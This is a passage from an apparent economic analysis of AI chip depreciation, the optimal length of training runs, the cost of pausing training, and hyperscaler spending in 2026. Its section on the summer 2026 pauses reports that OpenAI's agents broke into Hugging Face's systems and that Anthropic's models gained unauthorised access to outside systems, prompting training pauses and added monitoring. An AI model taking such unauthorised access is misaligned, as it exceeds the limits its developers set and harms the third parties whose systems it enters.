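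The theory only partly fits AI, since several developers already compete and each adds new chips every year, so there is no single moment when a leader's hardware is about to expire. Chips are also easy to repurpose. *Capital, Commitment, and Entry Equilibrium* (Eaton and Lipsey, 1981) focuses on capital specific to one product, whereas a developer that gives up on a chatbot can rent out its H100s. Because leaving is so easy, owning the chips does little to convince a newcomer that the developer will stay and compete.

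A long rental contract can be a stronger commitment than owning the chips, if the developer has to pay whether or not it uses them. The length of the contract then matters more than the life of the chip. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on such contracts.

### How long should a training run last?

Hardware progress might also limit how long developers spend on a single training run, since one that starts later can use better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T. It buys its chips and starts training at time S. If computing speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the total computing done per dollar by the deadline is proportional to

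exp(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting increases the first factor and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives a best run length of

T − S = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues used g = 0.281, so the best run lasts about 3.6 years. If the deadline is six years away, a developer that started immediately would get 6 units of computing. It would get 7.1 by waiting about two and a half years, but only 4.1 by waiting five.

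The limit gets shorter if other things improve too.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last row in May 2026 and have corrected the calculation twice. The text still gives a limit of under three months, which the corrected table no longer supports.

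Epoch AI later compared the theory with data on 38 large language models. Since 2020, training time for the leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year. With newer estimates of progress, the limit was 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). Training runs would reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Hardware progress has only a small effect on this limit. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Without hardware progress, the longest worthwhile run would be 10.9 months, so obsolescence shortens it by only about two months. The real effect is probably smaller, because the model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, although the developer can keep using them afterwards.

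The limit could still affect competition for chips. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If developers can't keep lengthening their runs, they will have to accept slower growth or use more chips at once.

### Does depreciation make pausing costly?

Chips lose value while they sit idle, so a pause might seem too expensive for a developer with billions of dollars of them. On $30 billion of chips, depreciation is $1.25 billion a quarter on a six-year straight-line schedule, or $2.3 billion if value falls 28% a year.

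AI chips lose value whether or not a developer pauses training, because Nvidia's next generation arrives on the same date either way. An idle chip may last slightly longer. By pausing, the developer gives up whatever the chips would have earned or produced in that time.

$30 billion buys 750,000 H100 systems at $40,000 each. Renting them out at the April 2026 contract price of $2.40 an hour would bring in about $3.9 billion a quarter, or $3.3 billion after running costs of $0.37 an hour. Adding depreciation to that figure would count the same loss twice, because a chip's value consists of its future income.

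Even the $3.3 billion applies only if every system stands idle. If the developer moves the chips to work worth 80% as much, the pause costs about $0.8 billion a quarter. The pause costs more if the training was worth far more than market rent, perhaps because it would have brought a new model to market before a rival's, but that extra cost comes from competition rather than the age of the chips. If many developers paused at once and offered their chips for rent, rents would fall and the alternative work would pay less.

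Depreciation does affect how much a pause costs relative to the original investment. In the earlier example where rents fall 28% a year, a new chip earns about $3,400 in its first quarter, or 15% of its value when new. If rents halve every year, it earns about $3,200, or 28% of its value when new. With faster depreciation, a one-quarter pause therefore costs slightly less in dollars but nearly twice as large a share of the chip's lifetime earnings. A developer with loans to repay could find this loss much harder to absorb.

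### The pauses in summer 2026

OpenAI paused some training in summer 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on the newest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

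While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI used at least some of the capacity for smaller training runs and tests. It also gave safety work priority in moving to its more secure computing systems. New monitoring needed compute too, equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitored. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls this "a substantial compute tax" but notes that it doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's internal inference. With that overhead, a fixed number of chips does about 17% less of the monitored work, and making up the loss at the same spending takes about seven months of hardware progress.

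OpenAI also said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a figure or say how many chips were idle. As a rough illustration, if a tenth of its end-of-2025 computing power had been idle for two weeks, renting that capacity at April's H100 price would have cost about $140 million. OpenAI rents its chips, so the cloud companies that own them bear the loss of value first.

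Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. It had resumed most of this training by the end of August. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic described these reassignments in some detail but didn't say what happened to the chips used for the paused training.

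The two pauses show that developers can stop part of their training for weeks despite owing rent on expensive hardware. They are poor evidence of what a complete or lengthy halt would cost, because neither company tried one.

Worries about competitors appear more clearly in the companies' statements. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. The explanation quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is about one developer pausing alone. By August, Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. A coordinated pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, though developers would still owe rent and loan payments.

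### Capital spending in late 2026

Even very profitable companies were struggling to fund their spending on data centres. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

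Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts spending by the same companies, excluding Oracle, at $207 billion, up from $113 billion. The $113 billion figure is higher than PYMNTS Intelligence's total for all five companies, so the two sources must define spending differently. The four companies expect to spend close to $750 billion combined in 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year, and the company planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

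Depreciation on these purchases will reduce profits for years. If 60% of the $750 billion went on chips and other equipment with a six-year life, the four companies' annual depreciation would rise by $75 billion, or by $150 billion with a three-year life. Investors were already uneasy in November, when 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

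The companies may be spending heavily to meet customer demand rather than to race each other. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, and none of the 180 executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed planned to cut their AI budgets. The spending totals also include buildings and equipment for ordinary cloud services, and much of the computing power goes to customers who aren't developing leading models.

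A company might hesitate to cut back even when its investors want it to, because it could fall behind its rival. In the two-developer model, if one of two equal companies halved its purchases while the other's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the first would have 69% of its rival's computing power a year later. If stocks were growing 1.3-fold a year, it would have 87%.
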